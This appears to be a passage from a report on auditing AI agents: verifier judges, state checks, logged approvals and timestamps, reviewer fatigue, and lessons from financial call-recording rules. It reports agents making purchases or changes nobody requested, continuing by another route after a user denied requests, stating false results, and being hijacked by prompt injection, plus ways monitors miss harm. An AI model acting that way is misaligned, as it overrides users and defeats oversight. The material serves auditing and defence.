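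A drop from 4 to 1 with six runs each could easily be chance (p = 0.24), so it only hints at an effect. Asking for a fuller account without the statement of authorization made little difference (3 of 6 against 4 of 6). The judge's written reasons are consistent with the drop. Across the browser and file tasks, it mentioned that the agent had acted as instructed in 16 of 31 misses but in only 1 of 35 correct detections. Setia and colleagues counted these phrases by keyword and did not establish that they caused the misses.

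The combined judge also caught all 30 harms, even though it was given the same text as the trajectory judge. The wording seems to have mattered only when the judge had nothing to check it against. If a task description says an action was authorized, an auditor can treat this as a claim and look for the approval in the system the company uses to grant permissions.

### What screenshots reveal and what they hide

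Screenshots show more than a click log but less than full access to the software. Wei and colleagues compared them with state checks on 120 finished desktop tasks that people had also judged. For the screenshot method, a language model picked out the important steps from the text log and examined their screenshots, and it could request more. For the state checks, a program written for each task read the state of the application. The state checks matched the human verdict on 113 tasks, and the screenshot method matched it on 95.

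Many of the judge's mistakes involved small on-screen details. In one spreadsheet task, the agent had to enter "alpha" and "beta" in two neighboring cells but typed both words into one. The result looked almost right in the screenshot, but the file showed which cell held the text. A keystroke log might also have exposed the error, since it would contain no Tab or arrow key between the words. In other cases, the agent formatted the wrong selection or edited a field in a panel that was mostly hidden. Command-line work was also hard to judge, because a screenshot shows only the lines currently in view and the error message may have scrolled away.

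Sun and colleagues measured how much reading the state adds to checking the screen. In 74 Android tasks, VeriCUA confirmed 19 of 33 real successes with screen checks alone and 29 when it could also read files and databases. It wrongly accepted 3 of 41 failures either way. Screen checks alone left more than half of the tasks undecided, which is better than guessing but means an auditor still has to resolve them.

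How a judge uses its screenshots matters too. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, developed the Universal Verifier for web tasks. It works in these steps:

1. It writes a list of criteria from the task alone, before it receives the agent's session.
2. It rates every screenshot for relevance to each criterion and examines the most relevant ones.
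3. It scores the session once from the text of the actions and again with the screenshots, and looks for discrepancies.
4. It searches separately for changes that the user did not request.

This procedure caught errors that a hurried reviewer would miss. One agent reported that a model improved a score by 6.2%, when the research abstract on its screen gave 2.8%. Another copied the name "Cardon" as "Caron". A third was supposed to compare shipping options for a car part but also added the part to the shopping cart without being asked, similar to what happened with the service plan. Across three web benchmarks and two agents, the Universal Verifier found at most 2 such unrequested changes per 100 sessions, compared with 40 to 108 false or unsupported claims. At a rate of 2%, a firm with 10,000 bookings a month would still have 200 unrequested changes.

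The table compares the Universal Verifier with two earlier judges, WebVoyager and WebJudge. Rosset and colleagues tested them on 140 sessions labeled by in-house experts and 106 labeled by outside annotators. Each cell lists the in-house figure first.

| Judge | Failures accepted as successes | Successes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager with GPT-4o | 45%, 60% | 24%, 12% |
| WebVoyager with GPT-5.2 | 10%, 28% | 44%, 18% |
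| WebJudge with o4-mini | 22%, 40% | 33%, 12% |
| WebJudge with GPT-5.2 | 7%, 26% | 57%, 29% |
| Universal Verifier with GPT-5.2 | 1%, 8% | 32%, 31% |

The earlier judges also received screenshots, so access to the screen doesn't explain the fall from 45% to 1%. WebVoyager received every screenshot, up to 30, and WebJudge received up to five that it rated as relevant. Some of the improvement came from a newer model, and the rest from handling the evidence better. To measure what the images contribute, someone would have to run the same judge with and without them and compare both sets of verdicts with human labels.

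The 1% figure is also probably too favorable, because the designers used the in-house sessions while developing the Universal Verifier. The outside labels aren't fully independent of the verifier, because the comparison uses answers that annotators could revise after reading its verdict and reasons. Measured against the annotators' original answers, the verifier accepted 5% of failures but rejected 62% of successes.

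Annotators changed 34 judgments, 31 of them from success to failure. Some annotators had clearly missed something. One had approved a search for the cheapest Porsche that met certain conditions because the agent had set the right filters, and then noticed a cheaper car in the results. Others may have deferred to a confident explanation. An auditing team could avoid this uncertainty by having people record their own verdicts before they read the model's.

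When only a recording is available, a stronger model can replace some of VeriCUA's search for evidence. On 1,019 recorded sessions with human labels, VeriCUA with Gemini 3 Flash was 87.2% accurate. The same model was 87.0% accurate when it made one quick judgment from the last five screenshots and the action log, and Claude Opus 4.8 reached 89.7% that way. On the 284 hardest sessions, VeriCUA's search raised Gemini's accuracy from 57.0% to 70.4%, but Opus reached 69.7% without it. Searching cannot recover anything the recording missed, such as an event that fell between two saved frames.

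### Mistakes in state checks

An audit that reads the state can still miss harm if it checks the wrong parts. The file tasks in the experiment by Setia and colleagues came with fixed checks, such as whether a stolen file had appeared in a particular folder. These checks caught only 8 of the 44 harms, while the state judge caught 39. The low score is unsurprising because Setia and colleagues had deliberately changed folders, file names and other details, but real agents also vary how they do things. For the boiler booking, comparing the customer's whole account before and after the call would reveal the plan.

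Fixed checks also contain ordinary bugs. In the photo program darktable, an agent labeled three pictures correctly, but the checking program marked it as having failed because it looked for the labels in a database file where that version of darktable no longer kept them. Wei and colleagues ran 450 simple tasks to find such problems. The checking program and a language model that reviewed the session disagreed on 159 tasks, and the program was at fault in 76 of these. An automated repair process fixed 68.

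In the 120-task comparison, the checking programs agreed with people on about 85% of the judgments before the repairs and 94% afterwards, while the screenshot judge agreed on 79%. Most of the advantage of reading the state therefore came from debugging the checks, and the debugging relied on a model that could examine the screenshots. An operator who writes a check once and never compares it with real sessions may gain much less.

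Some outcomes are visible only on the screen. A program can confirm that a diagram contains two boxes and an arrow but may not be able to detect whether the arrow appears to connect them. Wei and colleagues found 17 tasks with requirements of this kind and left them out of the benchmark. Excluding them makes state checks look somewhat better than they would on an unfiltered set. A misleading page layout would be just as hard to detect from a database.

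The greatest practical obstacle is access. The heating firm can query its own booking system, but an operator whose agent shops on other companies' websites usually can't read those sites' databases. The operator could instead have a separate program open the order page after the agent finishes and save the full list of items and charges.

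## Timing, order and missing clocks

A saved order page would show the heating firm that the customer has a service plan, but not whether the order went through before or after she said okay, or whether the $40 fee was still current when the agent read it out. Answering those questions requires a record of timing, as does knowing how long a person had to consider a request before approving it, or where the pauses and interruptions fell in a call. Timing can also convey information that never appears in the text.

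### Pauses on a call

A text log usually has one time per message, which isn't enough to measure a pause. Suppose the boiler agent starts reading out the terms at 14:02:10. The application saves the full wording at 14:02:11, while the phone is still playing it. The terms end at 14:02:17.5. She pauses for a second and a half and says okay at 14:02:19, and the speech recognizer's text reaches the log at 14:02:20. The log would show nine seconds between the terms and her answer, which looks like time to think them over.

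To measure the real pause, the application has to log when playback started and stopped and when the caller started and stopped speaking. These times would also show whether she talked over the agent. If she did, the log may contain words she never heard.

### Approvals missing from the logs

Many rules for agents concern order. An agent should get approval before it deletes a file or sends a payment, for example. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested whether existing logs contain enough to check such rules. They wrote five of them in a formal logic, covering deletions, switching off protections, payments, sending data out and operating devices. The rule for deletions is

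destructive(a) → once approved(a)

Under this rule, if action a is destructive, an approval of a must appear earlier in the log. Kekatos and colleagues then ran recorded agent sessions through MonPoly, an existing program that checks logs against rules of this kind.

The sessions came from three agent security datasets. AgentDojo tests whether prompt injections can hijack an agent. STAC contains attacks built from steps that look harmless on their own, and R-Judge contains agent records labeled safe or unsafe. The table shows the share of sessions in which each piece of information was available.

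| Information | AgentDojo | STAC | R-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock time of each event | None | None | None |
| Explicit approval of an action | 0% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| Confirmation by the user | 4.6% | 16.4% | 0% |
| What the action was applied to | 36.4% | 34.2% | 47.3% |
| Who received the message or money | 38.8% | 58.4% | 5.8% |
| Whether the action can be reversed | None | None | None |
| Structured record of the software's state | None | None | None |

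The AgentDojo logs contain no approvals, so no risky action could satisfy its rule, and MonPoly flagged every action of a risky type. The rules caught 70.1% of the successful attacks on GPT-4o, but they also flagged 36 of 123 harmless runs, or 29.3% (95% interval 22.0% to 37.8%). A list of suspicious keywords would have given the same verdicts. Banking tasks had the highest share of harmless runs flagged, at 79.2%, because a banking agent's job is to move money.

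In AgentDojo, the user sends one message at the start and then leaves the agent to work alone, so the user has no chance to approve anything and better logging would not have helped. STAC's users send several messages. A loose keyword search of those messages raised the share of sessions with apparent approvals from 1.2% to 14.5%, but a clear approval came before the harmful step in only 0.6% of sessions.

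Approvals are much more common in τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which the agent must ask before it changes anything. The search found a user's permission before the change in 52.5% of 1,980 sessions. About 89% of the sessions included a change, and in about four in ten of those the search found no earlier permission. None of τ-bench's 26 tools is an approval tool, so the permissions were all in ordinary messages, and an auditor who searched only the tool calls would have found none of them.

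Account history can reduce false alarms even when logs lack approvals and timestamps. Kekatos and colleagues replaced the general payment rule with one that flags a transfer only if the payee had never appeared in earlier account data. On the banking tasks, this cut the share of harmless runs flagged from 44% to 24% (from 11 to 6 of 25 runs), but the share of attacks caught also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%. The sample of harmless runs was small, though runs from other models showed the same pattern.

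### Order without a clock

A numbered list of actions is enough to check their order but not whether a deadline was met. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, built a checker called ContrAgent that can require an approval before a refund. It counts time in actions, so "next" means the agent's next action, whether that comes a second or a day later. If a rule requires a follow-up, ContrAgent reports a failure only if the session ends without one. These rules alone therefore cannot detect a follow-up that came too late.

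The datasets had no timestamps, so Kekatos and colleagues had to write their own logs to test deadline rules. In one example, an agent may export data only if the user consented within the past 24 hours. MonPoly passed an export 12 hours after consent and flagged the same export at 48 hours. This shows that the software can apply such a rule, but it doesn't measure how often real agents break one.

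One proposal is for agent logs to record twelve fields for each event, including a timestamp, an approval number, the source of the information and the state before and after the action. The harness that runs the agent already has all of this when it makes a tool call, so saving it should take little extra work.

### When the facts change during a task

An agent can follow every approval rule and still act on outdated information. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) includes tasks designed to make this happen. In one, an agent books a clinic appointment using emails, a calendar and a booking website. The website shows the agent the location of a session. When the agent makes its next booking request, the software moves the session elsewhere without announcing it. The original page stays available and now shows the new location.

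Claude Opus 5 attempted the same 16 bookings under three conditions, which differed only in what it received before confirming.

| Before confirming, the agent received | Correct bookings |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 0 of 16 |
| A reminder to check, with a link to the session page | 2 of 16 |
| The reminder, the link and the new location | 15 of 16 |

The difference between the last two conditions is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.003, corrected for all the tests in the paper). Opus followed the link in only 1 of the 16 runs with a reminder alone. The agent was limited to 48 actions, so displaying the location may have helped partly by saving the agent the actions needed to return to the page.

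Opus did much better on a task where the reimbursement limit changed partway through approving insurance claims. It got all 10 right with no extra information, because it looked up the policy again every time. The instructions may have prompted this, since they referred to the policy in force at approval. Claude Sonnet 5 had the same instructions but got 1 of 10 right. This rose to 9 of 10 when the website displayed the current policy before approval. That gain was significant in the test planned for it, but not after correction for all the tests in the paper. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 of 10 to 5 of 10 with the same display, which could be due to chance.

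These tests ran in a simulated workplace, with one attempt per task and condition. Kadu and colleagues timed each change to come after the agent received the old value. The result of 0 of 16 therefore measures how Opus handled an unannounced change. Real bookings would fail this way much less often if values rarely change midway.

To explain such an error, an auditor needs to know when the value changed, when the website displayed it, when the display reached the model and when the agent acted. Suppose the boiler agent quotes a $40 cancellation fee and books the appointment, and the firm's price list later shows $60. The transcript is the same in all four cases below.

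| Order of events | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Change, display, delivery, action | The agent received the $60 fee and quoted the wrong one |
| Display, delivery, change, action | The fee was correct when the agent read it and out of date when it booked |
| Change, display, action, with no delivery | The website sent the $60 fee, but the model never received it |
| Display, delivery, action, change | The fee was $40 at the time of the booking |

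The firm might retrain or replace the agent in the first case, add a final price check in the second and repair its software in the third. Nothing went wrong in the fourth. A web server's log records only what was displayed, so Kadu and colleagues separately saved what reached the model. Even that record doesn't prove that the model used what it received.

### Testing the records

A record of these events can be wrong, so Kadu and colleagues tested whether their software would detect the errors. They gave another AI agent their rules and copies of real session records, and it designed damaged versions of the records. In this kind of damage, for example, an altered timestamp can make the value appear to change before the agent first received it. The final booking looks the same, so checking only the outcome could miss the problem.

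The software caught 25 of the 39 damaged records, accepted 12 as clean and reached no verdict on the other 2. It also rejected 3 of 16 undamaged records. Simple checks of the raw logs caught 4 of the damaged records. Kadu and colleagues dispute 19 of the expected answers, so the software's true score could be somewhat better or worse.

The simple checks also did badly in a different test, designed by a model that had only the rules and the record format. They accepted 19 of 26 damaged records as clean, while the software caught 24 and accepted none. The gap was smaller in a third comparison, in which Kadu and colleagues counted only the kinds of damage that the simple checks were written to detect. On clinic records both caught 11 of 12, and on insurance records the software caught 10 of 12 while the simple checks caught 6. One clinic record that the software missed had the booking before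 the change, a reversal that alters who is to blame. None of these tests used naturally occurring damage, so the results can't predict how many faulty records an operator would catch.

These faults also occur without anyone planting them. While developing the system, Kadu and colleagues found 11 defects in their own software, and 7 of them had already affected records that contained a verdict on a model. An operator's logging software has probably had less scrutiny than theirs.

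### How far apart two timestamps must be

The four times in the fee example come from different computers. The firm's database records the change, while the agent's harness records the delivery and the action. If their clocks are out of sync, the timestamps can put the events in the wrong order.

Suppose each clock may be off by up to ε in either direction. Two events happen at true times t₁ and t₂, and the clocks stamp them s₁ and s₂, with errors e₁ and e₂. Then

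s₂ − s₁ = (t₂ − t₁) + (e₂ − e₁)

If two clocks are each accurate to within ε, their errors can change the gap between two timestamps by at most 2ε. An event stamped more than 2ε after another therefore happened later. If the gap is 2ε or less, the timestamps alone don't establish which event came first. For clocks with different tolerances, the threshold is the sum of the two.

Financial regulators already set limits on clock error. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1155* (2025) limits how far the clocks of firms on EU trading venues may differ from Coordinated Universal Time, the world's reference time. These limits have applied since 2 March 2026. (Separate rules cover the recording of traders' phone calls.)

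| Type of trading | Largest clock error | Coarsest timestamp allowed | Gap needed to order two events |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-frequency automated trading | 100 microseconds | 0.1 microseconds | More than 200 microseconds |
| Voice trading | 1 second | 1 second | More than 2 seconds |

If one automated system approves orders and another sends them, an order may have gone out before its approval even if the approval's timestamp is 150 microseconds earlier. If the approval's timestamp is 250 microseconds earlier, the approval definitely came first. Rounding the timestamps adds at most 0.1 microseconds to the gap needed to be sure which came first. In voice trading, two timestamps in whole seconds must be at least three seconds apart to establish this.

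Suppose a person approves a trade by phone and an automated agent places it. The phone system stamps the approval 14:03:07. If the system drops fractions of a second and its clock can be off by up to a second in either direction, the true time was between 14:03:06 and 14:03:09. An order stamped 14:03:08.5 by the agent's far more accurate clock could therefore have come before the approval, even though its stamp is a second and a half later. Improving the agent's clock would not help, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the phone system.

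The Commission's reasons for the looser limit also apply to people who supervise agents. Voice trades rarely involve many events in the same second, and there is a delay between agreeing a trade and entering it in the system. A more accurate clock would record the time of entry more precisely, but it still wouldn't show when the trade was agreed. The regulation therefore also requires firms to identify the exact point at which their systems apply the timestamp, and to show that this point stays the same. For an agent's click, that point could be when the model chose the action, when the harness sent it or when the website received it. If the log doesn't specify which, an auditor can misjudge the timing by more than the clock error.

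Sometimes the auditor can avoid comparing clocks. If the approval system issues a random number with each approval and the order includes that number, the approval must have come before the order. A saved copy of the page the agent received shows whether the fee was $40 or $60, so the auditor doesn't need to compare the page's timestamp with the database's.

### Approvals at machine speed

Even an approval that clearly came before the action means little if the person had no time to read the request. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a coding agent whose safeguards send five actions a day to a human reviewer with one whose safeguards send five hundred. Five hundred requests in an eight-hour day leave about 58 seconds for each, without breaks or other work. If a careful decision takes two minutes, the reviewer would need almost 17 hours.

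Many people don't read approval prompts. According to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), automatic approval played a part in 80 of 290 reports, and some users turned it on because they would otherwise get hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 reports, some of which also involved automatic approval, the prompts were uninformative. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains, and users can't see that code by looking at the prompt for longer.

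Developers who review an agent's code carefully may still approve its actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems did this more often than others, so awareness alone is unlikely to solve the problem. The answers are self-reported, and the sample is not representative of all developers.

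Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, used records of actual reviews instead. They compared the earlier and later reviews of each of 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code on GitHub during 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier reviews to 36.8% in the later ones. Between the first and last tenth of these people's reviews, comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

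The median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which could mean that reviewers were taking more care rather than less. Yu and colleagues think it more likely that the code waited longer in a queue and reviewers then spent less time on it, but the records don't separate waiting from reading. Agents' code may also have improved, which would justify more approvals and fewer comments. Approval rates for human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

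An operator could separate waiting from reading by logging when a request arrives, when it appears on the reviewer's screen and when the reviewer decides. The reviewer can't have spent longer reading the request than the gap between the last two times. At 250 words a minute, a 200-word request takes 48 seconds to read, so an approval after two seconds is good evidence that nobody read it. A ten-minute gap is much weaker evidence that someone did, because the reviewer may have been doing something else. One computer can record both the display and the decision, so differences between clocks don't affect the measured gap.

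The log should also keep requests that the user denied. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), one user described denying several requests, only for the agent to carry on another way. The user could no longer tell whether it was respecting the limit they had tried to set. If the log contained only approved requests, an auditor would find a series of permitted actions and no sign that the user had objected first.

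## Call recording in finance and call centers

Banks and brokers had trouble with incomplete logs long before AI agents existed. The electronic record of a trade shows the exact price, quantity and time, but not what a broker promised on the phone beforehand. Regulators in Europe, Britain and the US therefore require many firms to record these calls. Call centers also record calls, mostly to check on their own staff, and usually end up with far more audio than anyone can listen to.

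### Why a note of the call was not enough

The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures and swaps, gave its reasons for call recording in *Adaptation of Regulations To Incorporate Swaps* (2012). Recordings preserve evidence that witnesses might forget or remember differently. They show when a customer phoned in an order, which helps investigators tell whether the broker traded for itself first. They can also show what people intended, which is hard to work out from prices and quantities.

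Some firms objected that their written records were enough, and the Minneapolis Grain Exchange said keeping written and oral records with the same content would be duplicative. The CFTC required recordings even where other records already form an audit trail. Brokers write their own notes and choose what to include, so a broker who has just misled a customer is unlikely to write that down.

An automatic transcript avoids this weakness because nobody involved in the dispute writes it. The CFTC's reasons mostly concern what people said and when, rather than how they sounded. They are a strong argument for keeping the whole call instead of a summary, but a weaker one for keeping the audio in addition to an accurate transcript. The audio is still needed to check the transcript, for example when a customer disputes a "fifteen" in it.

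### Who must record, and for how long

MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment firms, made call recording mandatory when it took effect in January 2018. Its predecessor had let each country decide whether firms had to record calls (Hogan Lovells, *MiFID II telephone and email recording*, 2016). The table compares MiFID II with the British rules, set by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), and two US rules, one of them from FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body.

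| Rule | Who must record | Which calls | How long they keep them |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiFID II, Article 16(7) | EU investment firms | Calls about client orders or trades with the firm's own money, even if no trade follows | 5 years, or 7 if the regulator asks |
| FCA, SYSC 10A | Investment firms and many fund managers operating in the UK | Calls about arranging, dealing in or managing investments, even if no deal follows | 5 years, or 7 if the FCA asks |
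| CFTC, rule 1.35 | Futures brokers and some other registered members of exchanges | Calls that lead to a trade in futures, options or swaps | 1 year |
| FINRA, rule 3170 | Brokerages where many staff came from firms with a serious disciplinary record | All calls between the firm's brokers and customers or potential customers | 3 years |

FINRA's rule is the narrowest, and most US stockbrokers have no general duty to record their calls. The CFTC's rule also has large exemptions. Introducing brokers take orders and pass them to larger firms. There were 1,431 of them in 2012, and the CFTC expected no more than about 75 to have to record. The CFTC also exempted commodity trading advisors in *Records of Commodity Interest and Related Cash or Forward Transactions* (2015).

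The CFTC first proposed that firms keep recordings for five years, then settled on one year after firms complained about the burden. The official text in eCFR's *Regulatory records; retention and production* still had the one-year minimum in June 2026, with five years for most other records. In *Recording of telephone conversations and electronic communications* (2016), the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) gives complicated investigations as an example of when a regulator might ask firms to keep recordings for seven years.

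*SYSC 10A Recording telephone conversations and electronic communications*, which the FCA updated on 23 October 2025, requires firms to store recordings so that they can replay or copy them and nobody can alter or delete the original. Firms must also ensure that the recordings are accurate and complete, and check them periodically. Some of the requirements are older; the one for a written recording policy, for instance, closely follows *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/565, Article 76* (2017).

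A transcript can't replace a recording under these rules. The FCA makes one exception, letting certain small firms that mainly serve retail clients write a note instead, with the time, the participants, who started the conversation and the details of the order. Brokers exempt from the CFTC's recording rule must still keep a written record of each order. These exceptions save small firms money, but neither regulator justifies them by claiming that a note is as good as a recording.

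The Minneapolis Grain Exchange and the farm cooperative Land O'Lakes pointed out that a member might not know at the start of a call whether it would lead to a trade, so the member would have to record every call. Operators of voice agents have the same problem, because they can't know at the start of a call whether it will end in a complaint.

Firms also need to be able to find the right recording later. The CFTC originally wanted them to file each record by transaction and counterparty. Barclays replied that it sent and received over 2.4 billion electronic communications a year and would have to label them by hand. The CFTC then required only that firms be able to search their records by transaction, and in 2015 it relaxed that requirement for communications. Labeling is easier with voice agents, because the software that makes a booking can attach the booking number to the audio at the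 same time.

### What the LIBOR calls revealed

LIBOR was a benchmark interest rate used to set the cost of loans and derivatives worldwide. Each day a panel of banks submitted estimates of what they would pay to borrow, and an average of these became the rate. In June 2012 the CFTC fined Barclays $200 million for false submissions. Six months later the CFTC listed the case among those where recorded phone calls had served as evidence of market abuse.

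In a phone call on 11 April 2008, a Barclays employee told an analyst at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that the bank was not posting "um, an honest LIBOR". The employee said an honest submission would draw unwanted attention. During the financial crisis, a high submission could make a bank look short of money. The New York Fed published a transcript of the call in July 2012.

New York Fed staff also circulated a briefing that day, which reported that banks tended to understate their borrowing costs, citing contacts at the banks on the panel. The briefing gave the gist of the call, which was enough to warn policymakers. An investigator would also need to know which bank the caller meant and exactly what the caller admitted, and the recording was far better for that.

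But an accurate transcript would have been just as useful, because the admission was in the words. Much of the other evidence against Barclays was emails and chat messages in which traders asked colleagues for higher or lower submissions. The LIBOR case is therefore poor evidence that investigators need to hear tone.

Even an exact record of someone's words can leave room for dispute. Tom Hayes, a former trader at UBS and Citigroup, went to prison in 2015 for manipulating LIBOR, after a trial in which prosecutors relied on his messages and calls. In July 2025 the UK Supreme Court quashed his conviction, without needing to doubt the recordings, because the trial judge had misdirected the jury on whether a LIBOR submission could be genuine if a trading advantage influenced it.

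It is less clear that recording prevents misconduct. The Financial Services Authority, then Britain's financial regulator, reasoned in 2008 that recordings may make successful enforcement more likely, which would reduce the expected gain from market abuse. The CFTC cited this reasoning and expected its own rule to deter fraud. But bank staff generally knew that their employers recorded trading-floor lines, and some still discussed false submissions on the phone. The effect is also hard to measure. Recording helps investigators find misconduct, so the number of known cases could rise even if misconduct fell.

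The evidence on whether recording deters misconduct is better in policing, where researchers have run experiments. In *A Randomized Control Trial Evaluating the Effects of Police Body-Worn Cameras*, Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock (2019) assigned cameras at random among more than 2,000 officers in Washington, D.C., and found no detectable effect on use of force or complaints. Brokers may react differently, since they can lose their license over a recorded call, but the result is a reason not to assume that recording deters misconduct. Operators of AI agents depend less on deterrence because they need recordings mainly to find faults, which they can then correct in every copy of the agent.

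### Business on personal phones

In 2011 a trade group for introducing brokers warned the CFTC that those who didn't want to record their calls would find a way around the rule. The largest record-keeping failure since then has involved written messages. US securities rules require brokers to keep communications about their business, and firms archived company email and chat. But many employees, including senior ones, also discussed business on their own phones, by text message and on apps such as WhatsApp. The rules covered these messages, which regulators call off-channel communications, but the firms' archives didn't contain them.

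The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought its first major case over off-channel communications in December 2021, against JPMorgan's brokerage arm, which paid $125 million. In September 2022, 16 Wall Street firms agreed to pay $1.1 billion, and another round in August 2024 brought $390 million, according to Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Collects $390 Million in Latest Crack Down on Off-Channel Communications*. By the end of its 2024 fiscal year, the SEC had charged more than 100 firms and imposed more than $2 billion in penalties, by its count as quoted in BCLP's *SEC Off-Channel Communications Enforcement Sweep Continues*. Compliance Week put the combined total for the SEC and the CFTC at nearly $3.6 billion.

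The SEC's last large round of off-channel settlements came on 13 January 2025, a week before its chair, Gary Gensler, was due to step down. Twelve firms settled for a combined $63.1 million, according to A&O Shearman's *SEC Enters Into Off-Channel Settlements With Twelve Additional Firms* (2025). The average was about $5 million per firm, compared with about $69 million in September 2022, although the earlier firms were generally larger.

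Gensler's successor, Paul Atkins, has criticized the campaign. ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Chief Texting Crackdown Went Too Far* (2025) quotes him as saying that some record-keeping cases used resources out of proportion to any harm to investors. Fund managers made a similar complaint in ICI's *SEC Should Adapt Off-Channel Communications Rules for 21st Century* (2026), calling the penalties vastly disproportionate. Gensler had defended the cases by arguing that firms need good records to control their own risks.

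Regulators were still imposing some fines in October 2025, though at a much slower pace, according to ThinkAdvisor's *6 Must Know Tips for Compliant Texting* (2025). The duty remains in force. A court has since let a contested charge go ahead, according to *Litigated Off-Channel Communications Charge Survives Motion to Dismiss*, by the law firm Milbank.

The SEC now plans to narrow the rules. Brokers must keep communications about their "business as such", a 1961 phrase that the SEC has never defined, according to Sidley's *What to Expect in SEC Rulemaking*. The SEC's 2026 agenda included two record-keeping proposals, one for brokers and one for investment advisers, both labeled deregulatory. ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) reported that both were due in October. Neither seems to have appeared by early December.

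The fines are a poor measure of misconduct because they punished firms for failing to keep records, and the totals don't show how many of the missing messages were harmful. Law360's *SEC Off-Channel Sweep Led To Recordkeeping Compliance* argues that the campaign improved firms' efforts to keep records. That is plausible after penalties on this scale, but it doesn't show that their conduct improved.

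This lesson applies only partly to AI agents, because the company that deploys an agent largely decides which channels it has, whereas bank employees chose to use their own phones. The heating firm will have text messages to archive only if it connects its agent to a text-messaging service, and then it has to connect the archive too. The FCA requires firms to review their recording arrangements whenever they permit a new medium, and an operator could do the same whenever it gives an agent a new tool. It would have to consider what each tool can reach, because an agent with a browser can also write in the chat box of another company's website.

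A legal duty to record also leaves gaps, because it covers only the channels it names. MiFID II is broad, and ESMA's 2016 guidance on electronic communications includes video conferences and messaging apps. The CFTC doesn't require firms to record face-to-face conversations, and the FCA accepts written notes of them. None of these rules requires firms to record what a broker clicked on.

The FCA's recording duty also applies to equipment that a firm provides to, or permits for, "an employee or contractor". A voice agent is arguably neither, which leaves some doubt about whether a firm must record its calls. But the FCA wants recording arrangements to be technology-neutral, so a firm would be wise to record them.

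### The chance that a sample includes a failure

A recording helps only if someone examines it. The FCA asks firms to monitor their recordings periodically, in proportion to the risk, and doesn't expect them to listen to every call. In call centers, a supervisor or quality team listens to a few calls per employee each month and fills in a form about whether the employee greeted the caller, gave the required information and solved the problem. The usual estimate is that call centers reviewed 1% to 3% of calls this way, though it comes mostly from companies that sell software for analyzing the rest.

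Suppose a share p of all calls contains a certain failure, and a reviewer picks n calls at random. Each call has a 1 − p chance of being free of the failure, so the chance that all n are free of it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that the sample includes at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| How often the failure occurs | 5 calls reviewed | 100 calls reviewed | 1,000 calls reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
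| 1 call in 100 | 4.9% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 call in 1,000 | 0.5% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 call in 10,000 | 0.05% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

If the heating firm's agent takes 10,000 calls a month and fails in one call in 1,000, ten customers a month are affected. A 1% sample has a 9.5% chance of including any of them. For a 95% chance, the firm would have to review about 3,000 calls, which at six minutes each would take 300 hours. (The formula treats the 10,000 calls as an unlimited supply, so it slightly understates the chance when the sample is a large part of the total.)

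If reviewers find no failures in 300 randomly chosen calls, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1% (at 95% confidence), or 100 calls a month at a center that handles 10,000. Dividing 3 by the number of calls reviewed gives this upper limit approximately.

These figures assume that the reviewer notices every failure. If the reviewer notices only a share r of them, p becomes p × r. If one call in 1,000 contains a failure and the reviewer notices 60% of failures, a sample of 1,000 calls has a 45% chance of revealing the problem instead of 63%. For a blind spot, such as the unwanted service plans, r is zero, so even listening to all 10,000 calls wouldn't reveal the problem.

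Sampling is more likely to catch a recurring fault in a single AI agent than in one of many employees, because every sampled call comes from the same agent. Suppose a call center has 200 employees and reviews five calls by each. If one employee rushes the terms in 10% of calls, the reviewer has a 41% chance of finding even one example. If a single agent handles all the calls and rushes the terms in 10% of them, reviewers will find about 100 examples in the same 1,000 reviews. This advantage disappears if the fault affects only a small group, such as callers with a particular accent, because few of them will be in the sample. It also shrinks whenever the operator changes the model or its instructions, since earlier calls may be poor evidence of how the new version behaves.

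### Programs that check every call

Speech analytics software transcribes every call and searches or scores the text. Zweig, Siohan and colleagues (2006), researchers at IBM, tested an early version in *Automated Quality Monitoring for Call Centers using Speech and NLP Technologies*. Their program used the transcript to answer some of the questions on the quality form, such as whether the employee had used courteous phrases. It combined the answers with an estimate of how likely the call was to be bad, based on the words and on features such as the longest silence. It then ranked the calls so that people could listen to the most interesting ones.

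On calls to IBM's North American help desk, the ranking found three times as many bad calls as random sampling did for the same amount of listening, even with the speech recognition of 20 years ago. But the test covered only one company's help desk, and its results were checked against forms that human reviewers had filled in. A program trained on such forms learns to find what those reviewers noticed, so a high score doesn't show that it can find problems they regularly missed.

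Language models can now answer more of the questions on a quality form, and speech recognizers make fewer errors. But a program that reads only transcripts still misses much of what the sound conveys, such as the frustration in one-word answers on the clinical calls. Even if software analyzes 100% of calls, an operator still needs to know its recall and false alarm rate.

Suppose ten of the heating firm's 10,000 calls contain a failure, and a program that checks every call catches 80% of the failures and wrongly flags 2% of the other calls. It would flag about 208 calls, eight of which contain a failure. A reviewer who picked 208 calls at random each month would find a failure only about once every five months. So the program is worth having even though 96% of its flags are false alarms, provided someone has time to listen to every flagged call.

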